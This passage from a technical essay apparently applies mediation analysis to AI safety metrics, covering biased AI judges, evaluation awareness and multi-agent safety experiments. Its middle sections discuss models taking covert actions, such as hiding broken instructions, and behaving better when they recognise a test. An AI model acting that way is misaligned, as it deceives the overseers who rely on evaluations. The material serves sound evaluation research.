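| Conversations the judge passes | 64.5% | 81.5% |
| Harm per 10,000 among those it fails | 34.1 | 19.3 |
| Harm per 10,000 among those it passes | 10.7 | 8.1 |

The mediation formula now gives 0.645 × 8.1 + 0.355 × 19.3 = 12.1 for the new version with the old grades. The indirect effect shrinks from −4.4 to −1.9 and the direct effect grows from −4.4 to −6.9, so the share of the total effect that goes through advice drops from 50 to 22 percent. The bank would attribute most of the reduction to the fraud-line button.

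The errors of a judge this accurate matter so much because the new version rarely gives bad advice. About half of the conversations the judge marks as failures on that version are actually good, which makes failing look less dangerous than it is. The problem gets worse as a system improves, because false alarms make up a growing share of the failures.

An unreliable score biases a linear analysis in the same direction. Schuler and colleagues report that Ogburn and VanderWeele (2012), in *Analytic Results on the Bias Due to Nondifferential Misclassification*, showed that the bias generally runs this way for a mediator with two values, even without a linear model. However, errors in recording the treatment barely affected the mediated share in the simulations in *Misclassification of the mediator matters when estimating indirect effects*.

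Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2024), in *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator*, studied 20,000 American births to see whether older mothers have more premature babies because they more often have high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors miss many cases but rarely diagnose the condition in women who don't have it. Without a correction for missed diagnoses, the estimated indirect effect, through high blood pressure, multiplied the odds of a premature birth by 1.009 for each standard deviation of age. With the correction, the figure was 1.034. The direct effect also rose slightly, from 1.121 to 1.134, so the correction did not just move part of the effect from one route to the other.

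The correction uses variables related to the errors, here the mother's race and insurance status, instead of perfectly diagnosed cases. It assumes that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. A developer could try the same correction with the length or language of a reply. But the result would depend on a model of the judge's errors, and a developer can usually pay people to check some of the grades instead.

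### Errors that differ between arms

If the judge's accuracy differs between versions, the bias can be in either direction. Schultzberg's formula gives the resulting shift in the judged pass rate. Let *Se*₀ and *Sp*₀ be the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the old version, *Se*₁ and *Sp*₁ those on the new version, and *p*₁ the share of the new version's replies that are actually good.

observed change = (*Se*₀ + *Sp*₀ − 1) × true change + bias

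bias = (*Se*₁ − *Se*₀) × *p*₁ − (*Sp*₁ − *Sp*₀) × (1 − *p*₁)

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions, it adds no bias and only rescales the true change. A sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 multiply the change by 0.85 (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), so a gain of 2.0 points is measured as 1.7. The measured change has the correct sign as long as the judge does better than chance.

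Now suppose the judge passes only 87 percent of the new version's good replies, instead of 90. The new version's replies are good 65 percent of the time, up from 63. The bias is −0.03 × 0.65, or −1.95 points, and the observed change is 1.7 − 1.95 = −0.25 points, so a real gain of 2.0 points appears as a small loss. The pass rates look unremarkable, at 58.55 percent for the old version and 58.30 for the new.

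Several things could make a judge less accurate on one version than on another. Schultzberg warns that swapping the underlying model, unlike editing a prompt, may trigger self-preference, the tendency of AI judges to favour their own writing. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, note that judges often reward longer and more elaborate replies regardless of quality. Some graders read the model's written reasoning to detect deception. If an update makes that reasoning harder to follow, the same grader will miss more of the new version's deception and score it as safer.

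Error of this kind can also create an apparent indirect effect where none exists. Suppose the bank releases only the button, and the share of good advice stays at 70 percent. Harm falls from 19.0 to 14.6 per 10,000, entirely because of the button. But the new layout makes the judge more lenient, so it now passes 97 percent of good replies and fails only 80 percent of bad ones. The judged pass rate rises from 64.5 to 73.9 percent, and the mediation formula attributes 39 percent of the fall in harm to better advice. Hochstedler Webb and Wells warn that the biases from differential error are often unintuitive, so an analyst can't assume that the true indirect effect is at least as large as the estimate, as they could with non-differential error.

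### Why more test items don't help and human labels do

When the old pass rate is 60 percent, the true gain is 1.6 points and the judge is three points less sensitive to the new version, a test with 1,000 tasks per arm shows a loss 58 percent of the time. With 100,000 tasks per arm, it would show a loss about 99 percent of the time, because a larger sample reduces the chance error but not the judge's bias. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, the usual 95 percent intervals around raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 runs.

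Human labels can remove the bias because they measure the judge's accuracy on each version. People grade a sample of replies from both arms by the judge's own rubric, and the developer then corrects each pass rate:

true pass rate = (judged pass rate + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

This gives (0.5855 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 63 percent for the old version and (0.583 − 0.05) ÷ 0.82 = 65 percent for the new one, which recovers the gain of 2.0 points. With labels from the old version alone, the developer would have divided by 0.85 in both arms and still found a loss (0.3 points).

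For a mediation analysis, the bank must also correct the harm rate within each grade, because each grade includes both good and bad advice. It can do this with the same accuracy figures, provided the judge is no more error-prone in conversations that end in a loss than in other conversations.

Estimating the difference in sensitivity precisely takes more labels than many teams might expect. If people grade 300 replies per arm, about 195 will be good, and the estimated difference will have a margin of error of about six points, twice the difference that reversed the result above. Reducing the margin to two points takes roughly 3,000 labels per arm. A developer who can't collect that many can still report a range. If it knows only that sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most three points between versions, an observed change of −0.25 is compatible with a true change anywhere from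 −3.8 to +3.2.

Landesberg and Narayan propose a cheaper check. They use one system to learn how judge scores predict expert labels, then label a small sample from every other system and test whether the average gap between predicted and actual labels is zero. Among five configurations tested on 4,961 prompts, the check flagged one that they had designed to be unhelpful, whose labels averaged 0.31 below the prediction. GPT-5 supplied the expert labels, so the experiment shows that the check can detect disagreement between two AI graders, and human experts might disagree with both. The average gap can also be zero because errors cancel, for example when the judge fails more good replies and passes more bad ones. Such errors would not matter for comparing pass rates, but they would matter for splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts.

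### When a model behaves well because it recognises the test

Even with a perfect judge, a model's score can improve while its behaviour in real use stays the same. This happens if training makes the model better at recognising tests and the model behaves better when it recognises one. Developers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had to deal with the possibility that its training had changed the measurement and not the behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written rules against covert actions before acting. A model acts covertly when it secretly withholds or distorts relevant information, for instance by hiding that it broke an instruction.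 Across 26 tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. To check whether this recognition affected their behaviour, the researchers edited what the models had written about being tested. The models took covert actions less often with reasoning edited to present the situation as a test, and more often with reasoning edited to present it as real. The researchers concluded that they couldn't rule out recognition as a partial cause of the fall in covert actions.

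This is a mediation question with two competing mediators:

training → less willingness to act covertly → fewer covert actions on the test

training → more recognition of tests → fewer covert actions on the test

Only the upper route would reduce covert actions in deployment. Some invented figures show how far apart the test and deployment could be.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
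| Tests the model recognises | 20% | 70% |
| Covert actions when it recognises the test | 2% | 1% |
| Covert actions when it doesn't | 12% | 9% |
| Covert actions on the test overall | 10.0% | 3.4% |

With the new rates of covert action and the old rate of recognition, the overall rate of covert actions in the test would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.4 percent. The change in recognition therefore accounts for 4.0 of the 6.6 points by which covert actions fell, or 61 percent. If the model mistakes 5 percent of real conversations for tests, both before and after training, covert actions in deployment fall only from 11.5 to 8.6 percent, a reduction of one quarter compared with two thirds in the test.

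This split needs the same assumptions as any other. A crude, implausible scenario may be easy to recognise as a test and also offer little reason to misbehave, which would make recognition appear to have a larger effect than it does. Editing the model's reasoning avoids this, because the researchers decide whether it describes each scenario as a test. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and an inserted sentence may change more than whether the model recognises the test.

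Recognition could explain the whole fall for o3 only if the trained model recognised at least 97 percent of the tests, mostly without saying so. If training had changed nothing else, covert actions would still have occurred at least 13 percent of the time in unrecognised tests, yet the overall rate was 0.4 percent. Such frequent recognition seems unlikely, but newer measurements make it harder to dismiss.

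### How often models recognise tests

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured recognition in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three kinds of conversation: live ChatGPT traffic; traditional tests, including the covert-action tests from the 2025 study and coding and mathematics benchmarks; and replayed traffic, for which they deleted the last reply from each real conversation and had the model write a new one.

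For the first of three measures, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and judged whether it came from a test. For the second, a monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was evaluating its alignment. For the third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model is overseen or graded.

| | Live traffic | Traditional tests |
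|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

Replayed traffic was within a factor of 2.6 of live traffic on every measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, on the first measure, the copy labelled 5.1 percent of replays as tests, almost the same share as for live traffic. Traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the live conversations that the copy mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

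The first row of the table shows what a model can work out when asked, and the other rows show what it wrote unprompted. The true rate at which recognition affects behaviour probably lies somewhere between these figures. A developer who searches the reasoning for the word "test" may therefore miss many cases where recognition mattered, while one who relies on the 99 percent figure may credit recognition with improvements it did not cause.

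These rates also describe one model at one time. To estimate how much of a safety gain was due to the model recognising tests, a developer would need the same measurements before and after the safety training, and the effect of recognition on behaviour. The OpenAI comparison provides neither. It does show that tests can be made much less recognisable, and OpenAI has used replays to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release.

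Realistic replays are harder to make for agents (models that run commands and edit files) because the original files and websites may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. A GPT-5.4 discriminator, asked which of two continuations was real, chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give, when the simulator was given the original transcript, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

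### Checks to run before trusting the split

The developer should grade test replies and live replies from both arms with the same rubric and the same fixed version of the judge. Williams and colleagues did this across a release by freezing their grading prompts beforehand and rerunning them on live traffic afterwards. If the pass rate rises by 12 points on the test but only 2 in live use, the test score can't be a good measure of the behaviour that might have reduced harm. A fixed judge may still grade one arm's replies less accurately than the other's, so similar gains on the test and in live use could both reflect the same bias.

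Graders should see replies from both arms in random order, without knowing which version wrote them. They also shouldn't know whether the customer later lost money, since a known loss can make ordinary advice look careless. Graders may still recognize a version by its style, so the developer can ask them to guess which version wrote each reply. If they usually guess right, the blinding has failed and the human audit matters more.

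For that audit, the developer should draw replies at random from each arm, and from live traffic as well as the test, because a judge that is accurate on short test prompts may do worse on long conversations. A random sample of 300 replies from the bank's new version would contain only about 30 with bad advice, too few to estimate specificity. The developer should therefore oversample replies that the judge failed, then weight them back to their true share in the analysis. The developer should repeat the audit whenever the judge's model or instructions change.

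Finding out whether the gain depends on the model recognising tests requires an experiment. The developer can write each item in two forms, one that looks like a test and one disguised within a replayed conversation, and run both versions of the model on both forms. Suppose the chatbot's pass rate on fraudulent requests rises from 82 to 94 percent on the obvious items but only from 80 to 83 percent on the disguised ones. Disguising an item may make it harder, but it does so for both versions of the model, so the difference between a 12-point gain and a 3-point gain suggests that most of the improvement depends on the item looking like a test. The developer should also have a separate copy of the model classify the items. If it labels the disguised items as tests nearly as often as the obvious ones, the disguise has failed, and equal gains on the two forms would not show whether recognition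 matters.

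## Experiments and sensitivity checks that test the metric's causal role

The bank estimated that better advice accounted for half of the fall in losses. This estimate depends on customers who got good advice being otherwise similar to those who got bad advice. The bank can test the effect without relying on that assumption by randomizing which advice customers get. If it can't randomize, it can calculate how large a hidden difference between the two groups would have to be to overturn the estimate.

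### Setting the advice at random

The most direct experiment is the four-arm trial mentioned earlier, which randomises both the version and the advice. For each customer, the chatbot could draft two replies, one that tells the customer to check who they are paying and one that doesn't, and the software could pick one at random. Easily cheated customers are then equally common in every arm on average, so any difference in losses between customers on the same version who were told to check and those who weren't is an effect of the advice.

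Survey researchers do something similar when they can't control what people believe. *Analyzing causal mechanisms in survey experiments* examines whether opinions of a black and a white presidential candidate would change if respondents learned that both were Republicans. It proposes giving this information to a random subset of respondents, which lets researchers estimate both the total effect and the controlled direct effect.

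The bank's four arms also yield controlled direct effects, but not natural ones. Multiplying the average improvement in advice from the update by the average reduction in losses from good advice does not reliably recover the natural effects. *Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2011) gives a counterexample, recast here for the bank.

| Share of customers | Advice on the old version | Advice on the new version | Customer keeps their money after |
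|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Bad | Good | Bad advice only |
| 30% | Bad | Bad | Good advice only |
| 10% | Good | Bad | Bad advice only |
| 30% | Good | Good | Good advice only |

The update raises the share of customers with good advice by 20 percentage points, and good advice raises the share who keep their money by 20 points. Multiplying the two effects gives an estimated gain of 4 points. The actual result is a loss of 20 points, because the changes in advice cause 30 percent of customers to lose money they would have kept and 10 percent to keep money they would have lost. These numbers are extreme, but the same error arises whenever the customers whose advice improves respond to it differently from everyone else.

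### Parallel and crossover designs

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, combine the ordinary trial with the four-arm one. In their parallel design, the bank splits its customers at random into two experiments. One randomises only the version and shows the total effect. The other randomises both version and advice and shows the controlled direct effect. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect, under two further assumptions:

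- **Consistency.** A customer reacts to a piece of advice in the same way whether the chatbot would have given it anyway or the software imposed it.
- **No interaction.** For every individual customer, the rest of the update has the same effect after good advice as after bad.

The bank can see that the no-interaction assumption fails, because its controlled direct effect is −10 per 10,000 after bad advice and −2 after good advice. Equal averages wouldn't show that the assumption holds. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto describe a population in which the averages match, but the formula gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1, the largest possible.

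In an experiment on why people reject unfair offers of money, researchers used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in a region of the brain. Every participant wore the same apparatus and none knew whether it was active, which makes the consistency assumption more plausible. But the pulses affected responses to fair offers less than responses to unfair ones, so the pulses interacted with the fairness of the offer.

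Without the no-interaction assumption, the parallel design gives only a range. In a simulation based on an experiment about news coverage of immigration, the true indirect effect was 0.301. An ordinary trial put it between −0.175 and 0.825, and the parallel design put it between 0.090 and 0.693, so only the parallel design showed that it was positive. If hidden common causes are possible, the bank's ordinary trial is consistent with an indirect effect anywhere from −3,997 to +10.2 per 10,000. If the second experiment confirms the harm rates the bank saw at each grade, the range shrinks to between −27.8 and +10.2, but the bank still can't tell whether the update's changes to advice prevented losses.

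In a crossover design, each person first gets one version, chosen at random, and the researchers record the mediator. The person then gets the other version with the mediator held at the recorded value. This supplies the missing combination, provided that the first round doesn't affect the second. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) suggests that interviewing survey respondents again weeks later could make that assumption more plausible, at a higher cost.

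Bank customers will remember what the chatbot told them, but an AI agent in a staged task won't if the developer restores the saved starting state. The developer could therefore use this design to estimate natural effects on simulated customers, but would still need to show that real customers behave the same way.

### Encouraging good advice without imposing it

If the bank can't or won't impose a grade, it can still instruct the chatbot, in a random half of conversations, to mention checking the recipient. In an invented trial on the new version, this instruction raises the pass rate from 90 to 96 percent and lowers harm from 10.2 to 9.0 per 10,000. Dividing the change in harm by the change in the pass rate gives −1.2 ÷ 0.06 = −20 per 10,000, which is the effect of good advice in the conversations whose grade the instruction changed.

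The calculation assumes that the instruction affects losses only through the grade and never turns a pass into a fail. Either assumption could be wrong if the instruction makes replies longer and customers stop reading. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto raise a similar worry about writing exercises meant to make people anxious, because writing about a fear can relieve it.

The result also doesn't cover conversations that would pass or fail regardless, which may include the hardest ones. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of 1.2 would require about a million customers in each arm.

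To split the update's effect into direct and indirect parts, the bank would need to combine the nudge with random assignment of versions, and would still get only a range. In the immigration simulation, the range was 0.026 to 0.718, slightly wider than under the parallel design. That simulation also included a group nudged in the opposite direction. The bank can leave out such a group to avoid giving anyone worse advice than usual, but its range may then be wider.

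### Splitting the update into components

Switching parts of the update on and off is easier than controlling individual replies. Freire's *Lecture 20* calls this approach implicit mediation analysis and illustrates it with an experiment on American voters. Researchers mailed some households a reminder of their civic duty and added more social pressure for others. Turnout was 29.7 percent with no mail and 31.5 percent with the reminder. It reached 34.5 percent when the mailer also told households that researchers were studying them and showed their own voting records, and 37.8 percent when it added their neighbours' records. The researchers didn't have to measure shame or pride to find out which parts raised turnout. But because they added the parts in a fixed order, the results don't show what the neighbours' records would do alone.

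A two-by-two design avoids that problem by testing every combination of components A and B. In the bank's case, A is the training aimed at the rubric, and B is the rest of the update, which is the fraud-line button. The results are invented and are given as harms per 10,000.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 19.0 | 13.0 |
| With A | 15.5 | 10.2 |

The training reduces harm by 3.5 without the button and by 2.8 with it, or 40 and 32 percent of the total fall of 8.8. The mediation formula had attributed 68 and 50 percent to better advice, and had predicted harm of 13.0 for the training alone and 14.6 for the button alone. Harm was higher than predicted with the training alone and lower than predicted with the button alone, as we would expect if a hidden common cause had made the advice look more protective than it was.

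The experiment measures the effect of the training, not of the metric. The training may have made replies friendlier or conversations longer, and either change could have prevented some of the 2.8 losses regardless of the grade. The advice could also have prevented more than 2.8 losses while a side effect of the training caused others. The results don't show that raising the pass rate in another way would reduce losses.

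Estimating the averages takes relatively few customers. With 100,000 in each arm, the average of A's two effects is −3.2, with a 95 percent interval from −5.5 to −0.8. Testing whether A has a smaller effect when the button is present would take about nine million customers in each arm, because the difference is only 0.7.

Experiments on AI agents cost much less. In *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026), three agents play a game in which they must jointly contribute enough resources to reach a target. Under one rule, the poorest agent is eliminated if they fall short. For agents running GPT-5.1, Chen changed only the wording of the rule and kept the payoffs identical. When the wording named who would bear the loss, targeted elimination rose from 22 to 81 percent.

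Two other results from the game suggest that the bank should be careful about using its table to plan future releases. When the agents played repeatedly, they worked out the unnamed rule from past eliminations, so removing the name only delayed the targeting. Fraudsters might likewise adapt to a component that works at first. Switching the penalty from the poorest agent to the richest reduced eliminations for some models but increased them for others, so the bank should not assume its components will have the same effects on its next model.

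### A metric-only control

To test the metric more directly, the bank can train a version of the old chatbot solely to raise its rubric score, without adding the fraud-line button or any other safety training. The bank then randomly assigns customers to this retrained version or the old one and compares their losses. If a better score is enough to protect customers, those using the retrained version should lose less.

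If the score rises by 20 points but losses don't change, the bank should check that the score also rose in live conversations and that the trial was large enough to detect an effect before interpreting the null result. With 100,000 customers in each arm, an observed difference of zero has a margin of error of about 3.8 per 10,000. That rules out the fall of 6.0 that the mediation formula predicted for better advice without the button, but not the fall of 3.5 that the training achieved in the two-by-two experiment.

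Next, people should read a sample of the replies. If the chatbot has only learned to repeat a stock sentence, the null result shows that the rubric is a bad training target, but useful advice might still protect customers. If the advice did improve and a large trial still found no fall in losses, the bank has strong evidence against its explanation. Even then, the original update might have improved advice in other conversations, where it mattered more.

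If losses fall, the bank has learned that this way of raising the score reduces harm, but not how much of the original update's effect came through advice. The new training may also have changed other behaviour. The bank can make the result more convincing by raising the score in several unrelated ways, such as retraining the model, rewriting its instructions and choosing the best of several draft replies. If all of these cut losses by similar amounts, the advice becomes a more likely explanation than a shared side effect.

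### Withholding a safety measure

Most of these experiments withhold protection that the bank could give some customers. This is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the protection works. Before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that certain heart drugs were deadly, many doctors thought it unethical to withhold them. But once the bank has shown that its update prevents 8.8 losses per 10,000, it no longer has that justification, because withholding the update would expose customers to a known risk to learn why it works.

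The bank can estimate in advance that keeping 100,000 of its ten million customers on the old version would cause about 88 additional losses. To measure only the training, the bank could give those customers the button and withhold the training, which would cause about 28. The estimated effect of the training would be −2.8, with a margin of error of 2.2. Whether it is acceptable to cause 28 losses depends on what the bank would do with the answer. It might be acceptable if the bank is about to remove the button or spend heavily on raising the score, and if it compensates the victims. I would not accept it if the harm were suicide, for example, where staged tasks or nudges towards safer replies would be better.

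Another option is a staggered release, also called a stepped wedge, in which units start the treatment at different times and then stay on it (*Multiple Randomization Designs*, 2024). Developers who release updates gradually for technical reasons could randomise the order without adding to the delay. The bank could give half its customers the training first and the other half the button first, then give everyone both. It should compare the two groups in the same weeks, because the number of scams changes over time.

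The bank counts losses for 30 days after a conversation, so each stage has to last much longer than that. Otherwise many customers will get the other component before their 30 days are up. A staggered release also can't show effects that take longer than a stage to appear, such as customers learning to ignore the button. A small holdback group can show these effects, but its members go without protection for longer. With either design, the bank should set a rule for ending the experiment early if one group does much worse.

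### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

If the bank has only its ordinary trial, it can turn to sensitivity analysis.

On the new version, conversations that pass have 8 losses per 10,000 and those that fail have 30, a difference of 22. Suppose the advice protects nobody, but some customers have a scammer on the phone telling them what to type. If this hidden trait adds 50 losses per 10,000 regardless of the advice and is 44 percentage points more common among failures, it accounts for the entire difference (50 × 0.44 = 22). For example, the trait could be present in 10 percent of passes and 54 percent of failures, with 3 losses per 10,000 among customers without it and 53 among those with it.

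The calculation is this simple only if the trait adds the same number of losses at either grade. VanderWeele gives general formulas for this bias. A trait that adds 100 losses would explain the whole difference if it were only 22 percentage points more common among the failures. A trait that adds fewer than 22 losses could never explain all of it. If the scammer were present 22 points more often among the failures, instead of 44, that would explain half of the difference, and the indirect effect would shrink from −4.4 to −2.2.

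The traits that the bank has recorded offer a guide to whether such a trait is likely to exist. At the payments company in the earlier example, difficulty added 33 losses per 10,000 on the new version and was 64 percentage points more common among failures, so it accounts for 21 losses per 10,000. A hidden cause of the required size is therefore quite possible. The results of the two-by-two experiment would be consistent with a weaker hidden cause. If the trait were 16 percentage points more common among failures, the advice would prevent 14 losses per 10,000 instead of 22, and the indirect effect would be −2.8, the same as the measured effect of the training with the button present.

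### Correlations and E-values

Researchers often summarise the strength of a hidden cause in a single number, such as the correlation *ρ* that Imai and colleagues use in their 2010 paper. The analyst fits one regression that predicts the mediator from the treatment, and another that predicts the outcome from the treatment and the mediator. If a hidden trait affects both the mediator and the outcome, the parts that the two regressions leave unexplained are correlated, and *ρ* is that correlation. The data can't be used to estimate *ρ*, so the analyst recalculates the indirect effect for a range of values and reports the value at which the effect reaches zero.

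In the experiment on news reports of a Ku Klux Klan rally, the indirect effect kept its direction unless *ρ* was below −0.68. Political conservatism, an obvious possible confounder, tends to increase both concern for public order and tolerance of the Klan. It would therefore probably make *ρ* positive, so it couldn't account for the finding. In *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes*, a study of where Australian doctors work after fires, the estimates reached zero at a *ρ* of about 0.10, and their confidence intervals had included zero even before the sensitivity analysis.

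When harm is rare, *ρ* can make a result look more fragile than it is. In a linear model, the indirect effect reaches zero when *ρ* equals the correlation between the metric and the outcome within the arms, which is about −0.03 at the bank. That is close to zero, but even the trait that raises losses from 3 to 53 explains only 0.3 percent of the variation in losses on the new version, because almost nobody loses money with or without the trait.

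When the metric and the harm are both yes-or-no variables, the three-number method in *Exploring mechanisms of action in clinical trials of complex surgical interventions* fits better. The first number describes how strongly the hidden trait affects the harm, the second describes the trait's association with the metric in the control arm, and the third describes how much the intervention changes that association. The third number is useful in cases like the payments company's, where difficulty was 50 percentage points more common among failures on the old version and 64 points more common on the new.

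Mediational E-values, which Smith and VanderWeele (2019) propose in *Mediational E-values*, use risk ratios instead. An E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden trait would need with both the mediator and the outcome to explain away an effect. For an effect with risk ratio *RR* above 1,

E-value = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

At the bank, the indirect effect lowers harm from 14.6 to 10.2, a ratio of 0.70. Because the effect is protective, the analyst inverts the ratio to 1.43, which gives an E-value of 2.2. With 100,000 conversations in each arm, the end of the 95 percent interval closest to no effect gives an E-value of 1.8.

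The formula comes from bounds in Ding and VanderWeele (2016), *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*. The paper applies the bounds to a study of genetic variants that raise the risk of lung cancer partly by increasing smoking. The estimated direct effect, which bypasses smoking, was a risk ratio of 1.72. The hidden trait could explain away this effect only if both of its ratios exceeded 1.72 and at least one exceeded 2.83.

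The ratio on the mediator's side compares how common the trait is in the two arms among people with the same mediator value. Treating it as the trait's association with the mediator is an approximation.

An E-value of 2.2 gives limited reassurance at the payments company, where hard conversations led to losses 12 times as often as easy ones. Neither an E-value nor *ρ* shows whether a trait strong enough to explain away the result exists. The 2010 method also excludes common causes that the update changes, such as the length of the conversation.

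### Bounds with a declared allowance for error

An analyst can state how far each assumption might be wrong and report every result still possible, rather than ask what would reduce an effect to zero. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, October 2026) takes this approach to auditing models that simulate how patients fare under different treatments. Qi and Xiong ask what share of patients would have a bad outcome under treatment A but not under treatment B.

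Matching the observed frequencies isn't enough to establish how many patients treatment A harms relative to treatment B. Suppose each treatment leads to one of three equally likely health states, and half of the patients in each state then have a bad outcome. Two simulators can both reproduce these figures while one implies that A harms nobody relative to B and the other implies that it harms a third of patients. One third is the maximum if treatment affects the outcome only through the health state and no hidden factor links a patient's health state to their later response.

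Qi and Xiong relax both conditions with two "budgets". One limits how often a patient in a given state would respond differently under the two treatments, which allows for a direct effect. The other limits how much lasting differences among patients can make the stages depend on each other, which allows for a hidden common cause. In the three-state example, the largest possible share harmed is one third plus half the sum of the budgets. With budgets of 0.05 each, it rises from 33 to 38 percent. When the budgets total one third, it reaches 50 percent, the same limit as with no information about health states.

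Qi and Xiong also checked two public simulators. In one, which models treatment over two visits, they ran 60 configurations with lasting patient differences, each with about a million simulated patients, and could not distinguish the dependence between stages from zero. In the other, which models sepsis, requiring one consistent set of patient responses gave no tighter bounds than comparing health states two at a time. These checks describe the simulators, and real patients may differ in ways the simulators leave out. Qi and Xiong recommend reporting results across a range of budgets, because observational data generally can't show which budget is right.

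The bank could use the same approach to put an upper bound on how many customers the update harmed, but it would need much smaller budgets. A dependence budget of 0.05 can add as much as 250 customers per 10,000 to the bound, when only 10.2 per 10,000 lose money on the new version. The bank would then learn only that the update harmed no more customers than lost money while using it.

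## A published mediation analysis of AI agent teams, examined

The bank example is invented, but Srinivasan and colleagues applied mediation analysis to more than a thousand runs of real AI agents. Teams often do worse on safety than a single agent, which they attribute to diffusion of responsibility: each agent keeps to its own part of the job, and none makes sure that the whole system is safe.

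### The sepsis task

In the main task, agents use 400 synthetic patient records to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers then run the program on 100 other records, 28 of them sepsis cases. The safety score is the program's sensitivity, the share of those 28 patients it treats.

The agents are instructed to reach a sensitivity of at least 95 percent at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so the budget covers treatment for only 14 of the 100 patients. A program that stays within budget misses at least half of the sepsis cases, while one that treats everybody gets a perfect safety score. A higher safety score may therefore reflect a more cautious trade-off rather than a better program.

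The ordinary team has a project manager and eight coders, who each write one module and can't message each other. The mediation analysis compares this team with five other arms:

- a single agent that does the whole job
- the same team with a group chat
- a team with a safety lead, a coder who is responsible for the safety of the whole system and may change any file
- a team whose manager writes a document of safety requirements before dividing up the work
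- a team with both the lead and the document

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arm on five Anthropic models, about 30 times per model, which gave 1,054 usable runs. The ordinary team's sensitivity was 59 percentage points below the single agent's on Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about 35 points below on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The gap was at most about 5 points on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

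One of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also read the transcripts and recorded three yes-or-no mediators for each run. These were whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any saw it harming patients (for instance, by missing many sepsis cases), and whether any tried to fix that harm.

### How much of each gain the mediators explain

The analysis regresses the safety score on the arm and the model, then adds the mediators one at a time. It treats any shrinkage in an arm's coefficient as the mediated part of that arm's effect. This is the older method, with the weaknesses already described.

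| Arm | Gain over the ordinary team | Drop when testing is added | Further drop when discovery is added | Further drop when fixes are added | Gain left | Share mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.039 | 84% |
| Group chat | 0.125 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.067 | 0.032 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 0.264 | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.118 | 0.064 | 76% |
| Safety document | 0.152 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.010 | 0.144 | 6% |
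| Lead and document | 0.318 | 0.063 | 0.013 | 0.122 | 0.120 | 62% |

The safety lead's gain of 0.264 means that about seven more of the 28 sepsis patients were treated. The mediators account for 0.200 of that gain (95 percent interval 0.108 to 0.308). They account for 0.009 of the document's gain (95 percent interval −0.060 to 0.069). The mediated share of the document's gain could therefore be as high as 45 percent, but the data support a difference between the two arms.

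The pooled shares combine very different results from individual models. The lead's share was 57 percent on Opus 4.7, 66 percent on Mythos Preview, 110 percent on Opus 4.6 and 149 percent on Sonnet 4.6. On Opus 4.1 the lead produced no gain to explain. The group chat's pooled gain came mostly from Mythos Preview, where the gain was 0.542. The gain was below 0.07 on three of the other four models.

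Srinivasan and colleagues also compared the arms by their 10th-percentile scores to see whether the interventions helped in bad runs. The ranking was similar to the ranking by mean, with the combination the most reliable and the lead second. But with 30 runs per model and arm, each 10th percentile depends on about three runs. The mediation regression covered only the mean, so it provides no evidence that a lack of testing and fixing explains the worst runs.

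### A share of 111 percent

In a second task, agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The gain from the safety lead was 0.015, which fell to −0.002 when the mediators were added to the regression. The published share of the gain that was mediated is 111 percent.

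A gain of 0.015 amounts to less than one article in 50. The estimated indirect effect is 0.017, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.036, so the lead may have had no effect through these mediators. The 111 percent share is unstable, as discussed earlier. With the same indirect effect and a total gain of 0.005, it would have been 340 percent.

The single agent had a clear gain of 0.124, so its result is more informative. The mediators accounted for 0.020 of that gain, or 16 percent, compared with 84 percent in the sepsis task. The upper limit of the interval for the indirect effect is 0.044, so a small sample isn't the reason for the low share. Agents in the ordinary team noticed harm in only 7 percent of runs, compared with 27 percent in the sepsis task, and Srinivasan and colleagues accept that diffusion of responsibility explains the gap less clearly here.

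### Nobody randomised the mediators

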